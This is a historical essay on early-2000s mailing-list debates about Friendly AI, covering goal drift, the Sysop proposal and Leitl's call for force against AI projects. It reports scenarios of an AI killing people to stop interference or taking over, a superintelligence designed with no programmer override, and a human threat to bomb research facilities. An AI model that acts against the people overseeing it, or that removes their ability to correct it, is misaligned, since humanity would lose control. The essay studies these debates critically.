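Yudkowsky and Leitl were both partly right. Selection can happen without intention, so Yudkowsky's question about supergoals doesn't settle the matter. But selection does require inherited differences, and Leitl never showed that a careful designer couldn't keep these too small to matter. Yudkowsky's reply is weakest for the early stages, because an AI that isn't yet superintelligent may not foresee the danger or be able to check its copies. He also treated some of the details lightly. On the problem of a hostile mind running inside the Sysop, he said the best answer he could give was to "politely ask the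 Sysop not to be evilly exploitable", and he thought the programmers couldn't be expected to handle such issues in detail.

The same argument came up again on SL4 in January 2004, when Yudkowsky listed the conditions for noticeable selection pressure: limited resources, frequent deaths, competing types with inherited characteristics, large differences in those characteristics and in reproductive success, a correlation between the two, and many generations. Perry Metzger disputed or played down every item. He wrote that many single-celled organisms have no appreciable limit on their lifespan and still evolve, and that slight advantages add up like compound interest. If two lineages start at the same size and one grows 1% faster per generation, it will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one after a thousand generations. But this works only if the advantage passes down intact for all that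 time, and Yudkowsky wanted error-checking to prevent such differences from arising. Metzger expected future entities to design their descendants rather than rely on blind mutation.

Yudkowsky replied to the last step of Leitl's argument less than an hour after Leitl's message about taxes. He wrote that "uncontrollable" and "friendly" are independent, since Martin Luther King and Gandhi were altruistic but neither docile nor controllable. He allowed that someone might still argue that a clever AI must be unfriendly as well as uncontrollable. He was right that being uncontrollable doesn't imply being unfriendly. However, if an AI can't be controlled, its initial design matters more, because nobody could correct it if it turned out to be unfriendly.

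### Samantha Atkins and the undefined target

Samantha Atkins raised an objection that didn't depend on evolution. Yudkowsky had told Leitl to imagine the space of possible minds and to build the AI "right smack in the middle" of the friendly part, where uncertainty about the borders wouldn't matter. Atkins answered on 19 September that he had not shown that this region was well enough defined, or that he could keep an AI inside it. She argued that since Yudkowsky himself said nobody could constrain a superintelligence, the original design would have to rule out unfriendly outcomes, and he hadn't given enough detail for others to believe that it did. She disagreed with Leitl's suggestion that the proposal was hot air, but thought it involved too much hand-waving. She also asked how the Sysop would define individual rights.

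The skyscraper comparison doesn't answer her objection. People can recognise a skyscraper because they have seen many, but nobody had seen a friendly superintelligence, and recognising something isn't the same as knowing how to build it.

Gingell had given the clearest statement of the problem a few hours earlier. He imagined a space of minds in which each mind is paired with the successor it would design, so that repeated self-improvement produces a sequence of minds. In Yudkowsky's picture, friendly minds surround a stable point, and a sequence that starts near that point stays friendly. In Leitl's picture, friendly and unfriendly minds are so finely mixed that the result may depend on how the first program rounds its numbers. Gingell found Leitl's picture more plausible, but attributed this to his own pessimism.

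Yudkowsky replied that Gingell should separate an AI's motives from its architecture. He proposed a "Friendliness Seeker", an AI whose purpose would be to stay friendly however much its architecture changed. Its makers would admit that they didn't know everything and tell it to follow what they meant, even where they had described it badly. He argued that if an AI kept its motives only by inertia, errors would build up from one version to the next. An AI that knew its motives could be wrong would have a reason to correct them, and Yudkowsky asked what could knock such an AI off course.

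This was a serious answer to Leitl's worry about goal drift, and Yudkowsky developed it in *Creating Friendly AI*. It only partly answers Samantha Atkins, because the first version of the AI has to understand roughly what its makers mean, yet Yudkowsky expected an AI to see the friendly region clearly only once it was superintelligent. Until then, he wrote, changes in its intelligence "should hopefully affect planning more than outcomes".

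She also suspected that Yudkowsky still relied on objective morality, because he had said that the parts of an AI would no more disagree about motives than about arithmetic. Her guess fits his views in 1998 better than his views when she wrote, since two weeks earlier he had called arbitrary supergoals the default. But he hadn't ruled out objective morality. On 6 September he told Zero Powers that if it existed, the AI would discard its makers' initial suggestions anyway.

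Leitl soon added that people disagree about what is friendly. On 1 October Leitl asked Yudkowsky to stop using the word, or at least to call the thing "Eliezer-Friendly". *Creating Friendly AI*, published the following June, gave a partial answer. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller can find out which side is safer and satisfy everyone's underlying wish. The example depends on that shared goal, and Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't think of an interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in such terms. After several pages on perfect Friendliness, he also wrote that he had made only a few common-sense remarks about what Friendly behaviour consisted of, and promised more concrete detail later. In February 2002 Leitl was still asking whose interests the AI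 would serve, and how it would keep serving them as it grew.

### Molloy's case for trying it

J. R. Molloy thought friendliness would come from the way people dealt with AIs. On 5 September Molloy wrote that anyone who can make one AI can make billions by copying it. Molloy proposed that developers let the AIs compete for the right to reproduce and terminate any that showed signs of unfriendliness, and expected that after many generations the survivors would be more trustworthy than any human. In 1998 Yudkowsky had flatly rejected a similar plan to select AIs for good behaviour.

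Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would be hostile in any situation, and whether Molloy had ever been bitten by a dog. Termination removes only the AIs whose makers see them misbehave. Leitl thought that an AI in wide use would eventually reveal a hidden malignant tendency or mutate into something dangerous. He later added that only the first AI to enter a loop of self-improvement would matter, however well the others behaved.

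Molloy also suggested a gentler version, in which researchers would befriend the AI as it developed. When Leitl objected that researchers aren't friends, Molloy asked why they couldn't be both. Molloy had also said that AIs would be friendly because that was the intelligent way to behave. Leitl answered that humans are intelligent and are also the biggest predators on the planet.

In the end Molloy appealed to experiment. Gingell had compared the hope for a friendly superintelligence to the hope that friendly bacteria would evolve into friendly people. Molloy replied that nobody could know without trying, and that with digital organisms the trial would take minutes rather than millennia. When Samantha Atkins doubted that anyone could program truly smart robots to be always friendly, Molloy told her, "We won't know until we try." That is reasonable advice for weak programs in a closed laboratory,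 but Leitl expected the first real success to be irreversible. Experiment would then be a poor way to test safety, because a failure could destroy the experimenters.

Yudkowsky didn't take Molloy's view seriously enough to argue with it at length. In a passage that Leitl quoted on 25 September, he compared himself and another member, Mitchell Porter, to physicists stranded in the fourteenth century, and Molloy to an alchemist with a theory of five mystical elements. Leitl complained that this alluded to people's mental abilities and didn't answer technical criticism. Barbara Lamar had a similar complaint. She had asked Yudkowsky whether cooperative coevolution, in which several populations of programs evolve by working together, would change relations between people and AI, and he hadn't responded. Only Leitl answered, saying that an AI would gain nothing from people except their atoms. Yudkowsky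 had by then lost patience with the list. On 24 September he told Samantha Atkins that only a rather small number of people needed to understand the project, and that most of them would almost certainly "Get It on the first try".

### Windshields for the sound barrier

Other objections concerned timing. In the exchange with Leitl about hardware, Samantha Atkins said that machines as complex as a human brain were at least one change of technology away, and that the software would not "magically come together". She guessed that advanced AI was at least two decades off. She wondered whether to shorten this estimate, because in six months the forecasts she had seen for basic nanotechnology had fallen from more than twenty years to about twelve. Leitl thought the hardware was further away than she did, and doubted that a personal computer matched more than a primitive insect.

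On 6 October Leitl described the sort of machine he would use to start evolving artificial creatures. It would link about a thousand signal-processing chips in a large computer case and simulate roughly a billion simple cells, each influenced by its neighbours. Leitl wrote that Yudkowsky was "below my radar screen" unless he acquired hardware far beyond this and tried to breed a superintelligence on it. Leitl could therefore consider Yudkowsky's project harmless for now and still regard AI as dangerous enough to justify stopping other projects by force.

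In the October thread "friendly AI research", Broderick guessed that mainstream AI researchers would find such research hasty, as if the designers of a horse and buggy were fitting a windshield to withstand the sound barrier, though he said this wasn't his own view. Yudkowsky was reminded of an old argument that worrying about runaway nanotechnology was like worrying that a car would escape into the wild and learn to live on tree sap. He said he would start worrying about that on the day cars learned to reproduce, and ended his message with "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy..."

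The joke's point is that engineers need decades to get ordinary vehicles to the speed of sound, which gives them time to strengthen the glass, whereas a machine that redesigns itself might not leave them enough. But this answers the objection only if early AIs can improve themselves quickly.

### Minsky's Goldbach example

In the same thread, Brian Atkins had named Marvin Minsky as a researcher who was thinking about Friendly AI, since Minsky had attended Yudkowsky's talk on it at a recent Foresight Institute gathering. Yudkowsky replied on 24 October that Minsky hadn't got very far. He recalled Minsky saying that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) "might wipe us all out" to stop people from interfering, an early version of a now familiar story about AI. Yudkowsky classed this as the mistake of letting a subgoal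 override a supergoal, and said he had written Minsky off "unless something new pops up".

This is weak evidence of what Minsky thought, because the account is Yudkowsky's alone and he said the wording was approximate. The dismissal is also too easy. Killing people is a mistake for an AI that solves the conjecture in order to benefit them, but it could be a sensible subgoal for an AI whose makers gave it no other goal, and makers have to know how to avoid that case. Yudkowsky evidently came to find the story useful, because his Riemann hypothesis example in *Creating Friendly AI* is a version of it. His AI kills people as a side effect of acquiring computing hardware, whereas Minsky's kills them so that they can't interfere.

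### "Call me when you have running code"

Max More, at least, thought the subject was ready for discussion. In November 2000, he said in *AI safeguards* (More 2000) that he had already put machine intelligence on the programme of the Extropy Institute's next retreat, including whether safeguards were feasible and how to implement them.

In April 2001, Yudkowsky released the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* for comment, and two researchers reacted roughly as Broderick had predicted. McCullagh (2001) had asked academics what they thought of it for *Making HAL Your Pal*, an article in *Wired*. A well-known researcher, whom he didn't name, described the essay as "worthless speculation" and asked Yudkowsky to call when he had running code. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, said that he wasn't concerned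 at all. He argued that making any reasonably intelligent system was so enormously difficult that friendliness would be easy to solve by comparison. Two responses are too few to show how common this reaction was among academics.

In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the institute had always said it had no code and was begging for the money to write some. He asked what it was supposed to do in the meantime, and how people would know it was worth funding if it did nothing. He wished McCullagh had described at least one of the paper's technical ideas, so that a cognitive scientist could judge it.

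He answers the demand for code fairly but doesn't address Halevy's claim that friendliness will be easy once intelligence is solved, for which Halevy gave no argument. Even if friendliness is much easier than building an intelligent machine, it could still be too hard to leave until afterwards. Yudkowsky had a good answer on timing, which McCullagh quoted: if AI was fifty years away, people had fifty years to plan. It was harder to say whether anyone could plan usefully for a machine whose design nobody knew. In September Yudkowsky had told Gingell that "we can't specify cognitive architectures". In April he told McCullagh that the institute had something "any fairly advanced AI project" could readily implement, but nobody could test this until such a project existed.

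## 2000 to 2001: Disputes over delay, bans and the use of force

Leitl believed that nobody could make a superhuman AI friendly, so he concluded that somebody had to stop people from building one too soon. Few other Extropians agreed. Extropians had spent part of that spring attacking Bill Joy's call for relinquishment, and they used many of the same arguments against Leitl.

### Why Extropians feared delay

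In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as the main threats to humanity. When the article reached the Extropians list in March, M. E. Smith expected many members to disagree with Joy's view that the end of humanity "can and should be prevented".

Max More replied in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, which appeared on Extropy Institute's website on 7 May 2000. He argued that relinquishment was unworkable and wrong. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are fairly easy to detect. If only responsible people gave them up, the technologies would pass to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". More called this unilateral disarmament, and wanted open societies to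 develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves. He also thought enforcement would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but left that argument for a separate piece.

He did accept some restrictions, such as Drexler's idea of nanomachines that stop working without a scarce ingredient. He granted that transhumanists had to keep addressing the danger of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI", and asked for more thought about ways to limit it. He hoped people would avoid the worst of the problem by merging with their machines gradually, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted.

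More's argument for speed suits some technologies better than others. A country that is first to understand a pathogen can make a vaccine. But being first with a superhuman AI protects nobody unless its makers can control it or have given it good goals, and More didn't explain how they would do either.

More's moral objection began with deaths that were already happening. He called ageing the "serial extinction" of humanity, and in the press release of 18 May, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), he accused those who would hold technology back of complicity in death. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might win eternal life. More thought relinquishment looked like a good bet only because Joy had left out most of the harm it would do.

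Leitl felt the same pressure. That September he complained that several thousand people were dying every hour while the list talked. At 6,000 deaths an hour, about 53 million people would die during a year's delay, a little under 1% of the six billion then alive. By this rough count, which neither man made, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. More rejected that kind of reasoning for two reasons. He put the chance of successful global relinquishment at practically zero, so he saw no reduction in risk to count. He also said that survival alone wasn't enough for him, and that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved the odds of survival. Someone who doesn't share his values has little reason to accept the second argument.

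Yudkowsky had argued in 1998 that delay also left more time for other disasters. In early 2001 he wrote that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but that Joy's remedies were unworkable. That October another member, Dan Clemmensen, made the same case for speed.

### Leitl's plan to hold AI back

On 28 September 2000, J. R. Molloy asked Leitl how he would make sure that AIs stayed friendly. Leitl knew of no way. He said the only thing that might work was not to build AIs with evolutionary algorithms until there were "mature uploads". He wanted to slow the transition, bring as many people as possible up to a level where they could compete, and then let it speed up again. He agreed with More that relinquishment couldn't last, but thought that speeding up some technologies while holding back others might save everyone.

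Leitl explained the next day that an upload fresh from a brain scan is still very human, while a mature one has edited itself extensively, needs far less hardware, and runs a thousand to a million times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience a year in under nine hours. He said a population of mature uploads could hold its own against evolved AIs. Leitl thought that a large project, if it started at once, could produce realistic simulations of individual nematode worms in ten to fifteen years, and then work up through flies and mice to people.

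Leitl admitted that, under this plan, everyone else would depend on the uploads to be kind enough to protect them from AIs and not to kill them. He later argued that uploads were preferable to AIs because a mind that starts out human should keep its compassion for at least the first few steps of self-improvement. He was therefore willing to rely on an upload's inherited values but not on values designed into an AI.

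In the meantime, Leitl wanted rules for research. Authorities would regulate programs that use evolution to rewrite machine instructions, and outlaw such projects in people's homes. Researchers would work in a secure building with no outside connection, carry data in but never out, and destroy old hard drives with thermite. He wanted to contain infectious code, though he didn't expect the rules to contain an AI, and to reduce the number of places where an accident could begin. To illustrate, if each project has a 0.1% chance of disaster in a year, a thousand independent projects have a 63% chance of at least one disaster, and a hundred have just under a 10% chance.

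Samantha Atkins thought the rules would cover ordinary software. Common ways to speed up programs also alter machine instructions, and she planned to write a tool that improved source code by evolution. "Regulated by whom?" she asked. She said regulation by the average politician would be worse than the danger. A member posting as CYMM predicted that writing superintelligent AI would be more addictive than heroin. CYMM didn't see how governments that hadn't stopped the drug trade in the Andes would stop 20,000 young programmers in dormitories and living rooms, who could hide their work with encryption.

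Leitl had already said that if somebody was about to build a superhuman AI too early, despite a worldwide moratorium, he "would nuke him without a second thought". CYMM replied that this might work against a state but not against scattered hackers. Leitl answered that he meant it literally and would destroy individual facilities if the threat was convincing. He added that he didn't like where this logic led and that there had to be a more constructive way out.

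### "Eugene's nuclear threat"

On 29 September, in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked Leitl whether he was so sure he knew better than the people running the facility. He wrote that they would have been clever enough to create an AI, and might have told Leitl that they had worked hard on Friendliness and that the chances were as good as they would ever be. Yudkowsky thought that even talking about such an attack made life less pleasant for everyone.

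He did claim to have a constructive way out: "One group creates one mind; one mind creates the Singularity." He thought technology would bring this about whatever anyone decided. Voting and laws make sense where people have to live together and make repeated decisions, but he regarded creating the AI as a single engineering decision. He thought the best available solution was to trust the engineer, because more politics and coercion would only reduce the chance of a good outcome. He said he wasn't arguing this merely because he expected to be on the team, and named Drexler and three members of the transhumanist circle as people whose benevolence he would trust.

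Within an hour he posted a correction. He trusted engineers' good intentions, but success also required competence, and he wasn't enthusiastic about trusting the competence of whoever got there first. He still thought coercion would make things worse, and reminded the list, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope". He thought all he could do was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first himself.

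His case depends on the claim that one mind will quickly surpass all the others. If AI improves slowly and many groups build it, its creation becomes a series of decisions that affect everyone, and he accepted voting and laws for decisions of that kind. Even a single decision can affect six billion people, and calling it engineering doesn't explain why only the engineers should make it.

### Hanson and EarthWeb

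Robin Hanson noticed that Yudkowsky had recently been much less trusting of EarthWeb, another way to make decisions, named after a novel by Marc Stiegler. Alex Bokov imagined it as a mixture of online discussion, commerce, auctions and email that would grow into an entity in its own right. It would use idea futures, a system of betting on claims. A contract might sell for 30 cents and pay a dollar if a claim proves true. Someone who thinks the claim is 60% likely expects to gain 30 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up. People who judge well win money, which gives them more influence over later prices.

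Bokov argued that EarthWeb might be enough to prevent a technological disaster. He didn't see why a market's decisions would be harder to enforce than an AI's, since software that controlled nanotechnology, if people had it, could carry out either. Yudkowsky replied that such software would itself have to be superintelligent, or somebody would break it. He also thought that controlling it would be too much power for any group of humans, and predicted that early versions of EarthWeb would consist of "six billion people shouting their prejudices at top volume".

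In a more careful argument, Yudkowsky said that EarthWeb could string together thousands of human insights, but that each insight would still have to fit inside one human mind. If people prejudiced against AI held most of the money, he argued, the prices would reflect that prejudice until those people had lost enough bets. That would take several rounds on similar questions with clear answers, and nobody could hold several rounds on whether the first superintelligence would be friendly. He also mentioned a "payoff problem", presumably that nobody could collect a winning bet on human extinction.

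Hanson compared these doubts with Yudkowsky's trust in AI researchers and called the combination "the Spock theory of who to trust", after the unemotional scientist in *Star Trek*. He argued that if people recognised that scientists knew better, they wouldn't bet against them, so scientists would in effect run EarthWeb anyway. Yudkowsky preferred to impose a choice that people wouldn't make for themselves.

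Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't trust scientists to run anything either, but that building one AI didn't mean running anything. He might trust a mature EarthWeb with one decision, as he would trust a successful engineer with one Friendly AI. But if the world had to trust a thousand teams to build a thousand AIs, he said, "we'd be doomed". He expected perhaps 80% of AI scientists and 70% of people in the street to have good intentions.

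These figures support his preference for a single project. If each of ten teams independently has an 80% chance of meaning well, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. But even with a single project, there is a 20% chance that the builders don't mean well, not counting the risk that they are incompetent. This is a large risk for someone who would soon urge designers to permit no unrecoverable error. He argued that he had no choice, and Hanson objected that other people might want a choice.

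### Dead researchers or a dead planet

On 1 October Leitl defended his threat by arguing that if he was wrong, some researchers would die, but if they were wrong, everyone would, perhaps including aliens millions of light years away. Yudkowsky answered that a mistaken attack could also destroy the planet, because without the AI people might not survive "grey goo", self-copying nanomachines that consume everything. He added that Leitl's mistake would involve deliberate murder. Yudkowsky said Leitl's principle would let anyone kill people who worked on a technology they feared. Opponents of genetically modified crops could bomb Monsanto's headquarters, and Yudkowsky himself would have the right to kill Leitl for slowing down AI.

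Leitl accepted more of this than Yudkowsky may have expected. He said he would also attack credible developers of grey goo, but not Monsanto, because modified crops couldn't end the world. He would want second, third and fourth opinions, and accepted that errors would still happen. He had worked in an animal research facility and judged the risk to his own safety worth taking. As a more peaceful option, he suggested settling people away from Earth, which would protect them from grey goo and engineered diseases but not from a superintelligence.

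Leitl's comparison justifies too much. If only expected deaths count, a one-in-60-million chance that an AI would kill all six billion people is enough to justify killing a hundred of its researchers. Almost any frightened person could claim a chance that large. More had accused Joy of rigging his argument in a similar way, and Yudkowsky was right to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned like this. Leitl's demand for several opinions helps only if the people giving them don't share his fears.

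### Finney's assumptions and the Turing Police

On 2 October Hal Finney listed four things Leitl had to assume about an attempt to evolve a self-improving AI: that it would work, that the AI would keep improving without hitting a bottleneck, that it would want to wipe out humanity, and that it would succeed. Finney doubted each one. He thought the complexity of a mind might grow faster than its intelligence, making each improvement harder than the last. An evolved AI might still be friendly in Yudkowsky's sense or find humans useful, and it might be unable to wipe them out, since "Super-intelligence is not omnipotence". If the four assumptions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 6%.

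A 6% risk of extinction would still alarm most people, so the list alone doesn't refute Leitl's argument. Finney's warning about the attacker does more to weaken it. Finney wrote that people can imagine a future in such detail that they forget how many others are possible, and that they should remember this before taking drastic action.

Finney also suggested that replacing humanity with a far more aware and intelligent form of life "may not be entirely evil", though he didn't say it should happen. Samantha Atkins replied that ending humanity instead of transforming it was "as bad as it gets". Hanson sided with Finney on 5 October, arguing that anyone who values something other than human DNA might prefer AIs, and that people could care about AIs as they care about children. Leitl replied that children won't eat their parents. He recommended caution until people knew how fast AIs would grow,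 since slow-growing ones would have reason to return favours. On 9 October Hanson agreed to be cautious, but expected AIs to grow slowly enough to have that reason.

Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute thought Leitl's plan was unrealistic. He saw no sign of the "Turing Police", who keep AIs from growing too powerful in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Leitl replied, in a message Atkins quoted on 2 October, that perhaps such a force should exist. He said that the debate had been fruitful for him and that its logic "drove me to adopt a position I formerly wouldn't dream to hold". He wasn't planning a political campaign, because he was no good at politics and didn't expect the threat to matter for two or three decades. He asked the institute to reconsider whether it would end up with the AI it meant to build.

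Yudkowsky told him that at least he was moving forward, and described the checks he would make before the final step. His team would observe how the AI handled ambiguous requests and whether it stayed Friendly after changing its own philosophy or architecture at least once without help. If it became more altruistic than its programmers and understood altruism better than they did, he asked, "then why not go for it?" This plan was more cautious than his remarks about trusting engineers suggest, but it still assumed that the AI's behaviour under observation would predict its behaviour once nobody could correct it, which Leitl doubted.

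Others then asked what policy would work. James Rogers wanted AI projects to plan an AI's release like a military operation, with hard limits on its resources until contingency plans were ready, and preferred to watch an unconstrained AI from a safe distance in space. But he opposed regulation on principle and thought it would be fruitless. Finney thought progress would be slow enough for the public to see the danger coming, and that governments might well create Turing Police. When Brian Atkins asked whether officials would watch every line of code that every hacker typed, Finney replied that he was predicting restrictions, not recommending them.

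Leitl gave his fullest answer on 3 October, calling enforcement oppressive, nasty and violent, but also responsible. He thought it would soon reach a point where it provoked more rebellion than it prevented, and he didn't want to go that far. He also didn't want any regulation until AI came near a dangerous threshold. He thought even perfect software couldn't exceed human intelligence on hardware below a certain capacity, so inspectors could look for hardware, which is larger than code. But he believed the internet as a whole already had enough capacity, so he also wanted to secure networks against worms.

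The two men still disagreed widely. Leitl was working towards molecular circuitry, which he needed for uploads but would also help AI, and Yudkowsky asked whether he took responsibility for that. Leitl compared it to genetic engineering, which can save a child from leukaemia or help make a weapon out of Ebola, and proposed that they agree to disagree. Yudkowsky said that inventors were responsible for both uses, but that the good effects of technology had almost always outweighed the bad, "As opposed to, say, politics". That record is poor evidence about superhuman AI, because people survived the failures of earlier technologies and learned from them, and Yudkowsky himself doubted that they would be able to do so with AI.

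Samantha Atkins had told Leitl that his attitude was based on fear and was more poisonous than what he feared, and that any researchers killed would have been a large part of humanity's hope. He replied that he wanted only to cull the most dangerous research for a limited period. On 5 October she said she doubted that anyone could say when that period would end. She didn't think he was a monster, but thought frightened people reach conclusions that won't get them what they want. She would accept some safeguards, but wanted to exhaust positive means first, such as open research and a vision of the future that ordinary people could support. When Leitl suggested finding brilliant psychopaths early and locking them up, she pointed out that sane people also make catastrophic decisions.

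### Who wanted to build and who wanted to stop

Yudkowsky thought people could design the goals of an AI and wanted to build one, while Leitl thought they couldn't and wanted to stop others from trying. Most of the others didn't fit either position. Clemmensen had no confidence that people could influence a superintelligence, but he wanted to reach one as fast as possible because he feared what humans would do before then. Samantha Atkins doubted that Yudkowsky had a workable design but opposed a moratorium. Rogers feared a careless release but still rejected regulation.

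The disputes of 1998 and 1999 don't fit the pattern either. Bostrom believed in designing an AI's values but was willing to wait, while Yudkowsky opposed designing them and wanted to hurry. Den Otter's opposition to a Singularity outside his control is closer to Leitl's view.

People who doubted the design therefore wanted a halt only if they also believed that AI was more dangerous than waiting and that somebody could enforce a halt without making things worse. Most members of the list rejected at least one of these beliefs, and their distrust of government made the second especially hard to accept. Yudkowsky later dropped his opposition to force, and in 2023 he called for states to enforce a ban on advanced AI by military means if necessary.

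### A retreat and a press exchange

On 6 November 2000 Brian Atkins told the list that the institute had found a competing AI project, due for completion by about 2003, with a "greater than zero" chance of "waking up". He wished AI had an equivalent of the Foresight Institute, which was already planning for the dangers of nanotechnology. Max More replied that he was planning the Extropy Institute's next retreat, probably in Las Vegas in February or March 2001, with a session on AI titled "Machine intelligence: Threat or opportunity?" Members would consider safeguards, compare Moravec's scenario of runaway machines with Kurzweil's scenario of a gradual merger between humans and machines, and discuss how to make the merger more likely. It is unclear whether the retreat took place.

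The Singularity Institute took up part of Atkins's wish itself. Yudkowsky told McCullagh in April 2001 that he hoped its guidelines for Friendly AI would become the equivalent of Foresight's guidelines for nanotechnology. Under Foresight's guidelines, nanomachines shouldn't copy themselves outside a laboratory, and only companies that accepted the guidelines should receive the necessary hardware. Both sides of the nuclear thread could support voluntary rules, and Leitl had praised Foresight for its early work on them. But Foresight's rules relied on control of special equipment, and no supplier could impose similar rules on a programmer with an ordinary computer.

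McCullagh's article led to a further exchange. He published it on Politech, his mailing list about politics and technology, and Leitl forwarded it to the Extropians on 20 April. Yudkowsky complained that the article was too much about him. He thought readers would have been more interested in a single sentence saying that Friendliness is what the AI wants to do, not something imposed on it. He also saw "a good chance" that the government would interfere and "mess up the Singularity". He was pursuing the project because it offered the best available odds, though not necessarily good ones.

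After the article appeared, members of the Extropians list again demanded running code. Leitl sided with the anonymous researcher who had called the essay worthless speculation, and said that nothing convinces better than "a killer demo". He might also have seen a successful demo as the first reason to attack the project. Adrian Tymes agreed about the code but was more sympathetic. Many months earlier, he had offered to help implement Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky planned for the AI, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for notes that never came. Tymes urged him to publish even incomplete notes while the publicity lasted. He saw at most a few per cent chance that this would decide between a Friendly AI by 2010 and an unfriendly one after 2030.

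Yudkowsky replied that the institute had one full-time worker, who was still busy with "Friendly AI". By 24 April he and Matthew Gingell were arguing about whether Flare was more than a standard tool for rewriting program text. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had been announcing Friendly AI when the subject changed, and asked whether they could discuss something he had actually written.

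## 2000 to 2002: Libertarian objections to an AI that keeps order

Most Extropians didn't want governments to decide who could build an AI. Yudkowsky's proposed Sysop, an AI meant to keep order, would have had more power than any government. From March 2000, members of the Extropians' mailing list argued about whether anyone who valued liberty could accept it.

### An operating system for the Solar System

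"Sysop" is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky defined it as a superintelligence that provides an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. On an ordinary computer, programs must request memory or disk space from the operating system, which blocks requests that would damage other programs. The Sysop would treat requests for matter in the same way. People could request anything, including an upgrade to superintelligence, unless it broke the rules of citizenship. They couldn't kill anyone, upload someone by force, or use more than their share of the Solar System.

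Yudkowsky suggested an equal share for each of the six billion people then alive. Anyone who created a new person might have to give them enough computing power to live on, so that people couldn't copy themselves into poverty. Those who wanted to stay biological could remain on Earth, where the Sysop would be unobtrusive. He imagined that people who disliked interference would hardly notice the Sysop. They could do as they pleased with their own matter, but would get an "illegal operation" error if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house.

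Yudkowsky explained why an AI that keeps order might be necessary by discussing *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people are software and live in separate communities called polises. He thought Egan had skipped the question of what keeps the peace. He argued that if attack is easier than defence, a single hostile superintelligence can destroy everyone who isn't already protected by another. New AIs would keep appearing, and eventually one would be hostile. For example, if one AI in fifty were hostile (a figure that isn't Yudkowsky's), the chance of at least one among a hundred would be about 87%.

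If defence is easier than attack, a ruler could create trillions of people inside an impregnable polis and torture them, and nobody could break in to help. Yudkowsky concluded that a single system would probably have to underlie all the communities. The argument about torture is especially awkward for libertarians because the victims have no liberty.

### Loss of personal control

The dispute began with den Otter, who wanted to gather a group of people and upload them all at once. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, thought nobody could do this for a thousand people before 2015, but that an AI with Sysop instructions was a realistic possibility by then. He urged den Otter to support creating a "Sysop Mind".

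Yudkowsky argued that if a thousand uploaded people became superintelligent and fought until one was left, each would have a 0.1% chance of surviving, while a Sysop had at least a 30% chance of working. On 14 March he wrote to the mailing list that nothing his opponents said about individuality or Big Brother changed the fact that 30% is more than 0.1%. He hoped to get all the major Extropians to agree.

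A member posting as sayke replied by giving uploading a 70% chance and the Sysop at most 0.1%, admitted making up both numbers, and asked where Yudkowsky got his. Den Otter asked the same question the next day. Yudkowsky's own 0.1% does follow from his assumptions, but these include a thousand evenly matched rivals who never make a truce. He gave no calculation for his 30%.

sayke's main objection was to the loss of control. Yudkowsky had said that people shouldn't insist on personal control if doing so was dumb, and sayke replied that "dumb" loses its meaning for someone who has no control. Yudkowsky answered that nobody controls their own neurons or quarks, and that staying in control only means using the tool most likely to work. sayke suggested several alternatives: escaping to Alpha Centauri, relying on mutual deterrence, or building a "very dumb" sysop that did no more than manage uploads.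 Yudkowsky thought that nobody could outrun a hostile superintelligence, that deterrence would fail even for nanotechnology, and that such a simple manager was probably impossible. sayke also asked about becoming the enforcer in person. "I don't trust you," Yudkowsky replied, explaining that he couldn't see sayke's source code.

But people could not stop using the Sysop if it failed, as they usually can with a tool. When den Otter asked who would monitor it, Yudkowsky said he had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it, because he thought the anxiety an override would cause was worse than the danger of omitting one.

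Den Otter asked how the list would react if a government proposed to implant chips in everyone to stop them from harming one another. He guessed that most members would be appalled, and he didn't see why greater intelligence made the same thing acceptable. Yudkowsky gave his usual reply that evolution had made humans corruptible, and said that an AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after women.

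This is a reasonable answer about corruption, but an AI can fail in other ways. Den Otter replied that a glitch, or some unknown feature of such minds, might make the Sysop abandon its instructions. Yudkowsky had said that if this didn't happen in the first few hours, people would be safe for ever. Den Otter pointed out that a few hours might be thousands or millions of years to the Sysop. He would accept a Sysop only temporarily, in an emergency.

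Yudkowsky himself had described an AI's motives as a "coinflip", and he still believed that minds above a certain level of intelligence could see which moral decisions were objectively correct. So he probably stopped treating objective morality as his default assumption sometime after March 2000.

### Who defines rights, and what happens to rebels

On 18 September 2000, Yudkowsky told Leitl that the best world he could attempt to create was one with a Sysop "instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights". Samantha Atkins asked how he would define those rights, and whether the Sysop would let her do something it considered wacky or overrule her for her own good. She said many people would find being overruled unbearably unfriendly. She expected some of them to rebel, and asked how the Sysop would be friendly to them then.

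Yudkowsky later made it fairly clear that the rules would protect people from one another and otherwise leave them to make their own choices, including about their own good. In *Creating Friendly AI* he also distinguished absolute physical power from absolute social power. He thought an AI could have the physical power to do anything but refuse to use it, and that people would then hardly know it was there. Yudkowsky sent the passage on this distinction to Samantha Atkins in May 2001, when she said that many Extropians were uncomfortable with the idea of a Sysop saving everyone.

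By March 2001 he had also issued a "Standing Challenge" to critics to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that the Sysop wouldn't allow. He ruled out intangible answers such as having nanobots "fully under my control".

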